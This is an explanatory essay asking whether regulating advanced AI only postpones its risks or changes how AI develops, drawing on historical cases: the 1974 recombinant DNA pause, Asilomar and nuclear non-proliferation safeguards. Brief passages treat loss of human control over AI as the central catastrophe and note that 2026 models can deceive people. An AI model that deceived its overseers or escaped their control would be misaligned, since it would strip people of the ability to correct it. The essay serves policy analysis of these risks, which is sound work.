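# Does regulating advanced AI only postpone its risks, or can it change how AI develops?

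## What it means to postpone a risk or to change a trajectory

Governments can regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by, for example, requiring developers to test models before release, restricting exports of the chips used to train them, capping how fast new models improve, or agreeing with other governments to pause development. Most of these measures delay development, and people disagree about what the delay achieves. Some critics think the same dangerous systems will still arrive, only a year or five years later. Defenders answer that rules influence which systems developers build, who builds them, and how well prepared the rest of the world is when they arrive. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes the broadest version of the defenders' case, arguing that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable because regulation shapes market incentives and so rewards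 some uses of a technology and punishes others.

The dispute sharpened in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalled that people had proposed a pause as early as 2023, and that it had made little sense then because there was no good answer to the question of what anyone would do with the extra time. Much of the disagreement about regulation concerns that question.

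### Compute, hazard and two kinds of risk

Developers build AI models with compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. Researchers measure the compute used to train a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. This amount has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, according to figures in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of rules for slowing AI. A frontier model is at or near the highest general capability yet reached. Pacing means slowing the improvement of frontier models without stopping it.

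The catastrophe in Gan's model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its hazard is the chance per month that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. Small hazards mount up. At a hazard of 0.01 a month, a year brings a cumulative hazard of 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe within that year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. (It falls a little short of 12 because a catastrophe of this kind can only happen once.)

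A state risk builds up with time spent in a given condition. Asteroids are the standard example, because the longer humanity goes without a way to deflect them, the more likely a collision becomes. A transition risk, which some writers call a step risk, comes from moving to a new condition, however long the move takes. The distinction seems to originate with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, which gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a transition risk.

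AI carries both kinds of risk. Each month a model is in use, it might act against its developers' intentions, so it is a source of state risk. Training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, is a step. Gan concludes that slowing down spreads the same gains in capability over more months, which adds state risk and leaves the risk of the steps unchanged. During a full pause there are no steps, but the models already in use keep running and adding state risk.

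### Moving the curve and changing its shape

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes changing when things happen from changing how they turn out. He draws the future as a curve, with time on the horizontal axis and how well things are going on the vertical axis. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future. If all progress, in science, wealth, institutions and morals, came a year early, the curve would shift left and keep its shape. A one-year delay would shift it right, and people would spend an extra year at roughly today's level before events resumed their course.

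Whether a slide does good or harm depends on whether the end of the curve slides too, which debates about progress seldom mention. Humanity's end might have a fixed date, as it would if the sun burned out or an asteroid struck. Or the date might depend on what people do, as it would if they invented a technology that killed everyone soon afterwards. Let v₀ be the value of a year at today's level and v₁ the value of a year at the end. If the end date is fixed, a delay of d years adds d years at today's level and removes d years from the end, so the total value changes by about (v₀ − v₁) × d. That is a loss whenever the final years would have been better than the present ones. If the end date moves too, people get the same future plus d extra years at today's level, a gain of v₀ × d. If a final year is worth ten of today's, a one-year delay loses the equivalent of nine present-day years in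 the fixed case and gains one in the moving case.

Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), a plain-language companion to Ord's chapter, compares faster progress that also brings the end date forward to skipping an early track on an album that keeps improving. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer. In this analogy, delaying progress restores the skipped song.

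Merely postponing a man-made catastrophe has some value, because everyone alive gets more ordinary life first. By Ord's estimate, though, it is worth little compared with a change in the odds of survival. Raising the chance of surviving the near future from 80 to 81 percent multiplies the expected value of everything afterwards by 81/80, a gain of 1.25 percent. If humanity could otherwise expect a million years, Ord estimates that shifting progress by one year matters about as much as a one-in-a-million change in the chance of survival. Ord's comparison counts a life in the far future as heavily as a life today. Readers who care mainly about people now living will give the one-year shift more weight, and for some of those people the entire harm of a delay is a year without a new medicine.

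Ord also distinguishes a lasting change from a change of date by asking whether the same thing would have happened later anyway. Farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably only made it happen sooner. The same is true of most scientific discoveries. A change is more likely to last if it saves something irreplaceable, or if it comes just before a choice that later generations cannot undo.

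Regulation postpones a risk, in the strict sense, if the same events happen in the same order and with the same chance of catastrophe, only later. It changes the trajectory if it makes a lasting difference to which systems exist, who controls them or how likely catastrophe is.

Regulation differs from Ord's sideways slide, which moves everything at once, because a rule on AI holds back AI while medicine, law, cyber defence and AI safety research carry on. In 2002 Bostrom proposed using this kind of difference deliberately. He called the approach differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that, for instance, vaccines arrive before new biological weapons. Forethought distinguishes this from advancing progress in general, and concludes that if advancing all progress at once would do harm, but advancing some parts would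 do good, then advancing the remaining parts is probably worse than advancing the whole.

### The argument that rules only postpone

Stated in full, the claim that regulation merely postpones AI's risks needs three premises.

1. Someone will build the technology anyway, in much the same form.
2. The danger lies in the step to the new technology and not in the waiting.
3. Nobody learns or builds anything useful in the meantime.

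If all three hold, a rule changes the date of the step but not its odds. If any one of them is false, the odds also change, for better or worse, unless two effects happen to cancel exactly.

The idea that someone will build it anyway draws support from what Bostrom calls the technological completion conjecture. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* defines it as the hypothesis that people will eventually obtain every capability the laws of physics allow, provided that scientific and technological effort does not cease. This is weaker than the argument requires, because "eventually" could mean centuries and people can often reach the same capability through different designs. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei accepts that the technology's progress is unstoppable but argues that people can still influence its course: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." On this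 view, the order in which people build things, the uses they choose and the manner of release all remain open. Whether rules can settle these matters is a separate dispute, but even if someone is bound to build AI, it need not be the same AI.

Bostrom supports the premise that waiting adds relatively little risk. *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion guide to his 2014 book, reports his judgment that the state risks of life before advanced AI are low compared with the risk of the transition itself. If he is right, a delay adds little danger, but it may still be useful. EA Forum's entry says that a transition risk creates no presumption for or against postponing, and that the best choice depends on the particular risk. If he is wrong and waiting is dangerous in itself, a longer delay increases the total risk. A delay could also reduce the total risk if advanced systems stay dangerous for as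 long as they run, because a later arrival means fewer months of exposure before any given date.

Most of the current disagreement is about what people would learn during a delay. Amodei's opinion changed as the models did. Amodei compares studying the alignment of 2023 systems to researching human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because those systems could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect. The models of 2026 can, and Amodei expects that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. Writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) agrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that time is useful, but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. They disagree about how much safety a year of research produces, which, as Gan points out, nobody has measured in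 units of hazard. Amodei's confidence is a reason for hope, but a regulator could not use it in a calculation.

People who want much stricter rules also make the "merely postpones" argument. The mathematician Olle Häggström likens the race to advanced AI to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in fog so thick that the driver can barely see a hand. In this analogy, Dario Amodei proposes slowing to about 50 km/h, when the only safe course is to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) later revised the figure to 85 km/h, after Anthropic offered to wait 14 days before applying each new frontier model to research on stronger ones. The analogy assumes what is in dispute, that the driver can see almost nothing at any speed and learns nothing on the way. Anyone who accepts that description of AI research should want to stop. But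 slowing down helps a driver who can see further than the car's stopping distance, and it helps a great deal if the fog is lifting.

### Four ways a rule could change the outcome

The most direct way to make a delay change the trajectory is to use the time for safety work. Safety knowledge consists of methods for aligning models (getting them to pursue the goals their developers intend), understanding what happens inside them, and testing them. Gan treats this knowledge as a stock, meaning that a method found this year keeps lowering the hazard of later, stronger models to the extent that it still works on them. A pause adds to the stock only if people do safety research during it. One option on the AI Futures Project's list is a temporary pause in which all compute serves customers. Gan compares this with a variant in which the compute freed from capability research goes to safety research.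 The two pauses could be equally long, but in the first, the existing models keep running and no compute goes to learning how to control the next ones, so the pause only adds exposure.

Regulation can improve the order in which technologies arrive even if the regulated company learns nothing. If a rule delays models that are good at breaking into computers, the people who maintain software can use the time to fix security flaws, perhaps with the help of weaker models. But it is hard to sort technologies into dangerous and protective ones. In 2002, Bostrom included superintelligence in his list of technologies to promote because he thought it could help with all the other threats, though he also considered it dangerous.

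Rules might also favour different designs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the chance of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are willing or obliged to hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei rejects the view that AI development is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. A law that made inspection a condition of sale would give developers a reason to build models that people can inspect. This effect could outlive the law through path dependence, the tendency of early choices to settle which technology prevails. Once one design has engineers, tools and customers, a rival has to be much better to displace it.

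Finally, a rule can change who builds the systems and which institutions are in place to deal with them. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the access of an employee, much as bank supervisors work inside some banks. He also hopes that a slower pace would leave time for public deliberation. If an inspectorate exists before a dangerous model does, society starts from a different position than if a legislature sets one up afterwards. But who sets the pace is also part of the outcome. Karpf notes that Anthropic was leading the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it, and asks whether the industry should be policing itself at all.

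### How a rule could make things worse

A changed trajectory is not necessarily a better one, since waiting prolongs people's exposure to other dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies the distinction between state and transition risk to the arrival of superhuman AI. It points out that a delay lets natural and man-made state risks accumulate and leaves humanity open to the transition risks of other technologies. A superhuman system that turned out well might have ended those risks. To reduce risk overall, a delay would therefore have to lower the danger from AI by more than it raises other dangers.

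*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) also recounts an economic argument for haste from the work of Leopold Aschenbrenner. In his growth model, a larger economy runs a greater risk of catastrophe each year, but a richer society is also willing to spend far more on safety. Under some assumptions, faster growth brings heavy safety spending sooner, so society passes through fewer dangerous years. The result depends on wealth actually turning into protection before a catastrophe happens. Because the model concerns economic growth as a whole, it does not directly show whether a rule that slows one technology would raise or lower risk.

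A unilateral pause can also change the trajectory by changing who builds the most capable systems. The AI Futures Project, whose estimates Gan uses, puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest competitor, and thinks the competitor would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. After a longer pause, the competitor would be in the lead, and it might be less careful. Amodei opposes a halt partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build the most capable systems first.

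A pause can also create an overhang, a buildup of unused compute or of known but unused methods that allows a fast jump when the pause ends. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory's compute quadruples in a year. If the speed of research rises with the square root of compute, a laboratory that stops for a year and then goes back to using half its compute for capability research will do that research at twice its former pace. Gan proposes letting it use only one eighth, which would restore the original pace and free the rest for safety. A rule that simply expired would not include this limit.

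### Three questions for any rule

To tell whether a rule changed when a technology arrived, one has to estimate when the technology would have arrived without the rule, which nobody can observe. The best evidence is usually indirect, such as what developers outside the rule's reach were doing at the time, or how soon work resumed after the rule ended. A rule can also matter without changing the date, as a testing requirement might if developers could meet it without delaying a release.

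Regulation changes the outcome if it changes which systems exist, who controls them or how likely catastrophe is. The first two changes leave traces that a historian can check, but a change in the likelihood of catastrophe hardly ever does, because a catastrophe that did not happen looks the same whether a rule prevented it or it was never going to occur.

In Ord's framework, a change is temporary if the curve later returns to its default path. Ord reserves the word "lasting" for effects that persist over something like a tenth of humanity's whole future, a standard no regulation can yet have met. A less demanding test is whether the change persists after the rule weakens or ends. If a developer tests its models for dangerous abilities only because a law requires it, and stops when the law lapses, the default path has resumed. The change would pass the test if the developer kept testing because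 its customers and staff had come to expect it.

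## The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research

In July 1974, eleven American scientists asked molecular biologists worldwide to stop certain experiments that joined the DNA of different organisms. Researchers paused this work for seven months, then resumed under safety rules that the US government loosened over the following years. The three questions are easier to answer for this case than for most technologies because the pause had a definite start and end and happened half a century ago.

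### From one cancelled experiment to a worldwide pause

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have assembled from different sources. By 1973 they could cut DNA with an enzyme that left "sticky" ends and attach a fragment to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry and sometimes pass to one another. They could then put the plasmid into the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which copied the foreign gene along with its own genes each time it divided.

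The first laboratory to hold back did so alone. Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. In 1971 a colleague warned that the bacterium, which lives in the human gut, might then spread a cancer-causing gene, and Berg's laboratory dropped the plan. The historian Doogab Yi recounts what followed in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025). Mertz had suitable molecules ready by June 1972 but sterilised them instead of putting them into bacteria. Nine months later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer copied recombinant plasmids in *E. coli*, using bacterial rather than viral genes. That autumn another of Berg's students, John Morrow, helped them do the same with frog DNA, without Berg's knowledge. Cohen and Boyer became the legal inventors of the technique,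 so the restraint of Berg's laboratory changed who got there first but barely delayed the result.

After Boyer described the work at a conference in June 1973, alarmed participants wrote to the US National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to lead a committee. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), an open letter usually known as the Berg letter, the committee asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. The first was building plasmids that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second was joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The committee asked only for careful thought before experiments with other animal DNA. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee,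 and called for an international meeting early in 1975. It admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

### Asilomar and the containment rules

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Donald Fredrickson, who issued the government's rules as director of NIH after the meeting, reconstructed it from tapes and interviews in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). He reports that the decisive vote came on the last morning, when an overwhelming majority approved a sentence from the British-based biologist Sydney Brenner: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Only four or five people then voted against the full statement, among them Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the Berg letter. The new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules the next day.

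*Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) replaced a ban on types of experiment with a proposed scale of four risk levels, each with matching precautions. At the lowest level, researchers would wear laboratory coats and not eat or smoke at the bench. At the highest, they would work behind airlocks, shower on leaving, and treat all air and waste before releasing it. DNA from mammals and birds required more protection than DNA from frogs because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. A few experiments, such as copying toxin genes, were to wait until better containment existed.

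NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976 and acknowledged in *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* that the Asilomar recommendations would have allowed work under less strict conditions. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes two kinds of containment. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, an isolated building or suite. Biological containment used bacteria and plasmids that could hardly live outside the laboratory. The ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, with standard plasmids counted as EK1. For EK2, researchers altered the bacterium or the plasmid, for instance by making the bacterium need special nutrients or die on contact with bile, and showed in laboratory tests that the foreign gene would almost never survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required animal tests to show the same. Every permitted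 experiment with *E. coli* had both a P level and an EK level.

Each barrier was meant as a backup for the other. Suppose one bacterium in a thousand escapes from a laboratory and one escaped bacterium in a million survives. If the two failures are independent, one bacterium in a billion escapes and survives. A careless technician can defeat the first barrier but has much less influence over the second.

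### What people learned, and when

The pause produced more ideas than data. Biological containment was not entirely new, but Brenner's session at Asilomar turned it into a programme, and one group there sketched a safer virus for carrying genes. Evidence about the hazard was harder to get because, as Fredrickson points out, researchers had stopped the experiments that would eventually have to provide it. Most of the learning therefore came after February 1975, once work had restarted under containment.

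By 1977 specialists had concluded that the laboratory strain K-12 was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut bacterium. In January 1978 virologists from seven countries met at Ascot in England and judged that copying viral DNA in bacteria was no riskier than handling the virus itself, and usually less risky. European researchers also tested the risk directly by joining DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus, to other DNA and measuring how well the result infected mouse cells. None of the combinations was as infectious as plain polyoma DNA.

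Regulators then relaxed the rules, though not always in step with the experiments. NIH issued looser guidelines in December 1978, but the European committee that had planned the polyoma test received the final results only in February 1980. The historians Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025) show in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* that competition also helped loosen the rules. At an NIH hearing in December 1977, a European adviser told Americans that laboratories in Europe had already begun virus experiments that US rules allowed only in facilities not yet available. France was preparing to allow work at P3 containment that the United States allowed only at the stricter P4 level. The evidence did point to lower risk, but fear of falling behind made officials more willing to act on it.

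*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for the US Congress, describes how NIH later relaxed its rules. In January 1980 NIH lowered the requirements for many experiments with K-12, the host strain in about 80 percent of all studies, and in July 1981 it exempted research with that strain. Two members of the NIH committee proposed replacing the remaining rules with a voluntary code, but the committee declined, and the April 1982 version still bound institutions that received NIH funding.

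### Did the pause change anything except the date?

Most of the affected work was delayed by between seven months and about two and a half years. Experiments that needed only ordinary precautions could resume after Asilomar. Those that needed EK2 bacteria had to wait for NIH to certify some. Singer lists the first certified systems, including a weakened strain called χ1776, as of January 1977. Some American work on animal viruses was delayed until the end of 1978.

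The science that followed looks much like what researchers had expected. Berg and Singer (1995) report in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that the technique had come to dominate biological research and that most experiments with it had become unregulated, to the point that good high schools taught them.

But the rules did change how one product was developed. Boyer, who co-founded Genentech in 1976, wanted bacteria to make human insulin, but copying the natural human gene required a P4 laboratory. The guidelines addressed the danger of unknown material in natural DNA, so Genentech hired chemists to build the gene artificially. Yi quotes one of them, Arthur Riggs, as saying that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". Genentech's partners made a human hormone this way in 1977 and insulin in 1978, and the resulting patents became fundamental to the biotechnology industry.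 The safety rule had favored a different method, which remained in use after the rule ended. But the product was still insulin, and Genentech might eventually have turned to synthetic genes for other reasons.

The committees and the practice of grading experiments by risk clearly outlasted the detailed restrictions, which meets the less demanding test of a lasting change. The NIH committee was still meeting in 1990, and NIH reissued its *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1994) "until further notice", eighteen years after the first version. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* traces modern laboratory rules to two principles from Asilomar: researchers should plan containment as part of the experiment, and its strength should match the estimated risk. Not every new habit came from the pause, however. Many virus researchers had already stopped sucking liquids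 into pipettes by mouth in the early 1970s because of an earlier scare about cancer viruses.

### Why it held

According to Berg and Singer and the National Library of Medicine's history, scientists universally observed the pause. Berg and Singer had helped organise the pause, and no inspector checked compliance, but historians have not found any violations from those seven months.

One common explanation for why scientists observed the pause is that few laboratories could do the work. The main researchers knew one another, met several times a year and depended on one another's enzymes and bacterial strains. They were still rivals, though. Charles Weissmann, a leading molecular biologist in Zürich, recalled a colleague's suspicion that the Americans had obtained the first interesting results and now wanted to keep everyone else out. Europeans complied anyway, perhaps because they expected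 a conference within months and helped organise it.

Public funding explains why researchers followed the NIH rules of June 1976 better than it explains why they observed the earlier pause, which NIH did not enforce. Under the 1976 rules, NIH could withhold grants, and other federal agencies adopted the same rules for the research they funded. The rules did not bind companies, and bills that would have covered them failed in Congress, but most companies chose to comply, according to Johnson. Today's frontier AI developers rely mainly on private money, so a rule enforced through research grants would not reach them.

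Recombinant DNA had already attracted commercial interest by the time of the pause, but no company yet had a product to lose by waiting. Newspapers were discussing the use of bacteria to make insulin by May 1974, and Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November, during the pause. Commercial pressure came later, as did the best-documented breach of the rules. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to copy the rat insulin gene, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The team discovered the mistake on 4 February, kept working with the bacteria for a month, and eventually destroyed them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time reported that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

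A clear list probably also helped. Any competent researcher could tell whether a planned experiment fell under one of the two types, and there was plenty of other work to do. But that clarity depended on the exact wording. When *Nature* dropped a word from the letter, the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson concluded that the letter had banned his life's research.

In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004), Berg puts the most emphasis on the fact that scientists themselves raised the alarm. He argues that the public trusted them because doing so went against their own interests, and that they settled the matter before a permanent opposition formed. He doubts that this approach would work where economic interests or moral convictions were already entrenched.

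### Criticisms of the pause

Critics disagree about whether the scientists did too little or too much. At the opening session David Baltimore, one of the organisers, excluded two subjects, the genetic engineering of humans and military uses. The activist group Science for the People sent an open letter urging that the pause continue until the public had a say, but participants never formally discussed it. Berg replies that the organisers had only about three days, that those applications lay far in the future, and that they had to address whether the next experiments would make people ill. This is a fair defence of one meeting's agenda, but it does not answer the complaint about who made the decision. In *Taking responsibility* (2025), Hurlbut argues that Asilomar's real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves, which won them autonomy in the short run but led to distrust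 later.

Others think the hazard never justified the trouble. Watson said so at Asilomar, and Berg and Singer concede that the people who saw no risk at all were right, after millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health. The precautions also cost money. Europe built a high-containment laboratory in Heidelberg that was soon obsolete. When a television interviewer asked Berg himself in March 1977 whether he would do it again, he said he did not know, according to the magazine Distillations.

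Fredrickson insists that later safety records should not count as evidence, because nobody at Asilomar could have seen them. That argument seems right about the decision to pause, but it is a weaker defence of keeping strict rules until the end of 1978, by which time specialists had discounted the main fear about the E. coli strain K-12.

The low hazard also limits what we can conclude from the case, because there was apparently no catastrophe for the pause to prevent. The pause and the rules that followed let scientists find out how large the hazard was before the technique spread to thousands of laboratories. If polyoma DNA had turned out to be more infectious inside a plasmid, the same committees would have had the evidence and the authority over grants to tighten the rules.

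### Heritable genome editing

In 2015 a group that included Berg and Baltimore again called for restraint, urging colleagues not to attempt heritable genome editing in patients. This editing, also called germline modification, changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm so that the change passes to later generations. *Trust in Science*, a 2017 comparison of the two cases, notes how directly the group invoked Asilomar. The March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development cited human germline modification as a precedent.

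The Chinese researcher He Jiankui broke this norm, announcing in November 2018 the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Scientists condemned the experiment, a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. The organisers of an international summit in 2023 declared that heritable editing remained unacceptable for the time being. So a breach need not end a norm, and this one led a government to add criminal penalties to what had been largely a professional understanding. But the twins will live with whatever the editing did to them, whereas the San Francisco team could destroy its bacteria in 1977. The norm also may not be permanent. In November 2026 Wits University reported on a national dialogue in South Africa about whether heritable editing could ever become acceptable.

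## Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling materials

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy told reporters that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He feared that a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists nine today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. South Africa also built a few bombs but took them apart around 1990.

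The difference between the 25 nuclear-armed countries Kennedy warned of and the nine that exist today does not measure what regulation achieved. In *The President's News Conference* (Kennedy, 1963), he was answering a question about a stalled treaty to ban nuclear tests, and he argued for the treaty by describing what might happen "unless we are successful". Some countries that could have built a bomb may also never have wanted one.

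### Why the material matters most

Governments that fear each other cannot rely on one another's word the way the biologists of 1974 did for seven months, so nuclear controls rely on a physical bottleneck. The general principles of a bomb have been public for decades, but the explosive material is very hard to make. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, and uranium counts as highly enriched at 20 percent or more. Plutonium, the alternative, occurs in nature only in traces. Producing it requires irradiating uranium in a reactor, then separating the plutonium from the intensely radioactive used fuel in a chemical plant. Both routes need large installations and specialised equipment, and inspectors can weigh the material they produce.

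The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, used this bottleneck to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. It recognised five nuclear powers, which promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members gave up the right to nuclear weapons in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. They also agreed to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

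### How safeguards work

The IAEA's system of checks, called safeguards, starts with a declaration in which a government describes the layout of each nuclear plant and the form, quantity, location and flow of the material inside. The government must send preliminary information about a new plant as soon as it decides to build it.

The next step is accounting. The stock at the start of a period, plus what arrived and minus what left, should equal the stock at the end. Inspectors then compare the records with the material itself. They count fuel assemblies, take samples for analysis, and check the seals and cameras they installed earlier. A government that wanted to cheat might falsify shipping records, substitute dummy fuel, or borrow material from another plant for the inspection.

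To decide how closely to look, the IAEA uses a unit called the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. It also estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn diverted material into metal bomb parts. In its 2022 safeguards glossary, the IAEA gives these values:

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
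|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| The same, as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | as above | 1–3 weeks |
| The same, inside irradiated fuel | as above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20 percent enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else the bomb needs. Detection time, the time available to notice a diversion, should roughly match conversion time, according to the IAEA guidance quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. So inspectors have to check stored plutonium metal far more often than ordinary reactor fuel.

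Accounts of nuclear material are never exact. In a plant that handled 800 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 percent would be 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. A government could remove small amounts over time and hide the loss within that error, so the IAEA looks for slow diversion as well as sudden theft.

The thresholds are partly political too. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) points out that the agency's 8 kg threshold for plutonium is more than the minimum for a bomb, and that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg. A state might therefore divert enough plutonium for a weapon while staying below the IAEA's threshold. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect plutonium about twice as often, and Moore describes the agency as chronically short of money.

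### Did the treaty and the threat of sanctions reduce the number of programmes?

Safeguards make cheating harder to hide, but they cannot show whether a country would have sought a bomb without them. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a review from the Washington research institute CSIS, covers 13 quantitative studies of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Six found that members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

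The treaty's effect is hard to measure because countries chose whether to join. One government might sign because it wanted reactor technology and had no interest in the bomb. Another might want the bomb but sign under pressure from allies, then find that inspections made a secret programme too risky. The treaty changed only the second government's behaviour, but both appear in the data as members without weapons. Governments also hide their intentions, and historians disagree about when some programmes began and ended. There are so few cases that classifying a handful differently can change a study's result.

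In 2016, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to get around this problem by estimating how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then comparing members with non-members that looked similar on this and other measures. The estimated chance that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members, a nearly sixfold difference. CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far, and hidden differences between the two groups would have to be large to reverse it. But researchers can match countries only on traits they can observe, which exclude a leader's private wish for a bomb. The treaty probably restrained some countries, but the sixfold figure could easily be too high.

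Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that sanctions have worked better than their record suggests. They seem to have failed against most of the countries that suffered them, but that record leaves out the countries that the threat of sanctions deterred. Suppose ten governments are considering a weapons programme and eight of them depend heavily on American trade and protection. If a credible threat deters those eight, only the two that care least about sanctions go ahead. Sanctions then fail against both, so a count of imposed sanctions shows no successes even though the threat stopped eight programmes.

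Miller tested the idea using data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions episodes, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. The threat of sanctions became credible in the late 1970s, after Congress passed laws requiring them. Miller finds that the threat deterred new programmes from then on, though sanctions did not stop those already under way. The finding addresses a decline in new programmes. According to Brown University's profile of the researcher, *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

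South Korea and Taiwan look like exceptions, since both stopped weapons programmes they had already started. In a doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller concludes from the cases of Taiwan and Pakistan that a credible threat can halt an existing programme if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. Later governments had more reason to expect sanctions.

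The NPT also came into force in 1970, exporters of nuclear equipment began coordinating their controls a few years later, and the Soviet Union had its own reasons to keep its allies from acquiring weapons. The fall in new programmes is consistent with all of these explanations, and we can't distinguish between them from the timing alone.

### Where controls failed

North Korea is the clearest failure. It joined the NPT in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* states that North Korea is the only country to have withdrawn, and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. The second claim may be slightly too strong, since American intelligence agencies suspected in the 1990s that North Korea already had enough plutonium for a bomb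 or two.

Inspectors can also count everything at declared sites and still miss a programme elsewhere. Iraq, an NPT member, ran a secret enrichment programme in the 1980s whose full extent became known only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA now analyses every technically plausible path to a bomb, including paths through undeclared plants.

Inspectors in Iran have lost access to much of what they used to count. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors return to those sites since (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). A second war, which began on 28 February 2026, damaged more facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The IAEA last estimated Iran's most highly enriched uranium at 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025, and it can no longer establish how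 much there is or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). At 60 percent enrichment, that stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Iran has also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never entered, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

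The system was never designed to restrain the five recognised nuclear powers as much as states without nuclear weapons. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the five accept safeguards only at selected facilities under voluntary agreements, and India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, accept them only for specified items. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. That is far below the peak of roughly 70,000 in the 1980s, but the number available for military use had risen by about 130 in a year, to 9,745.

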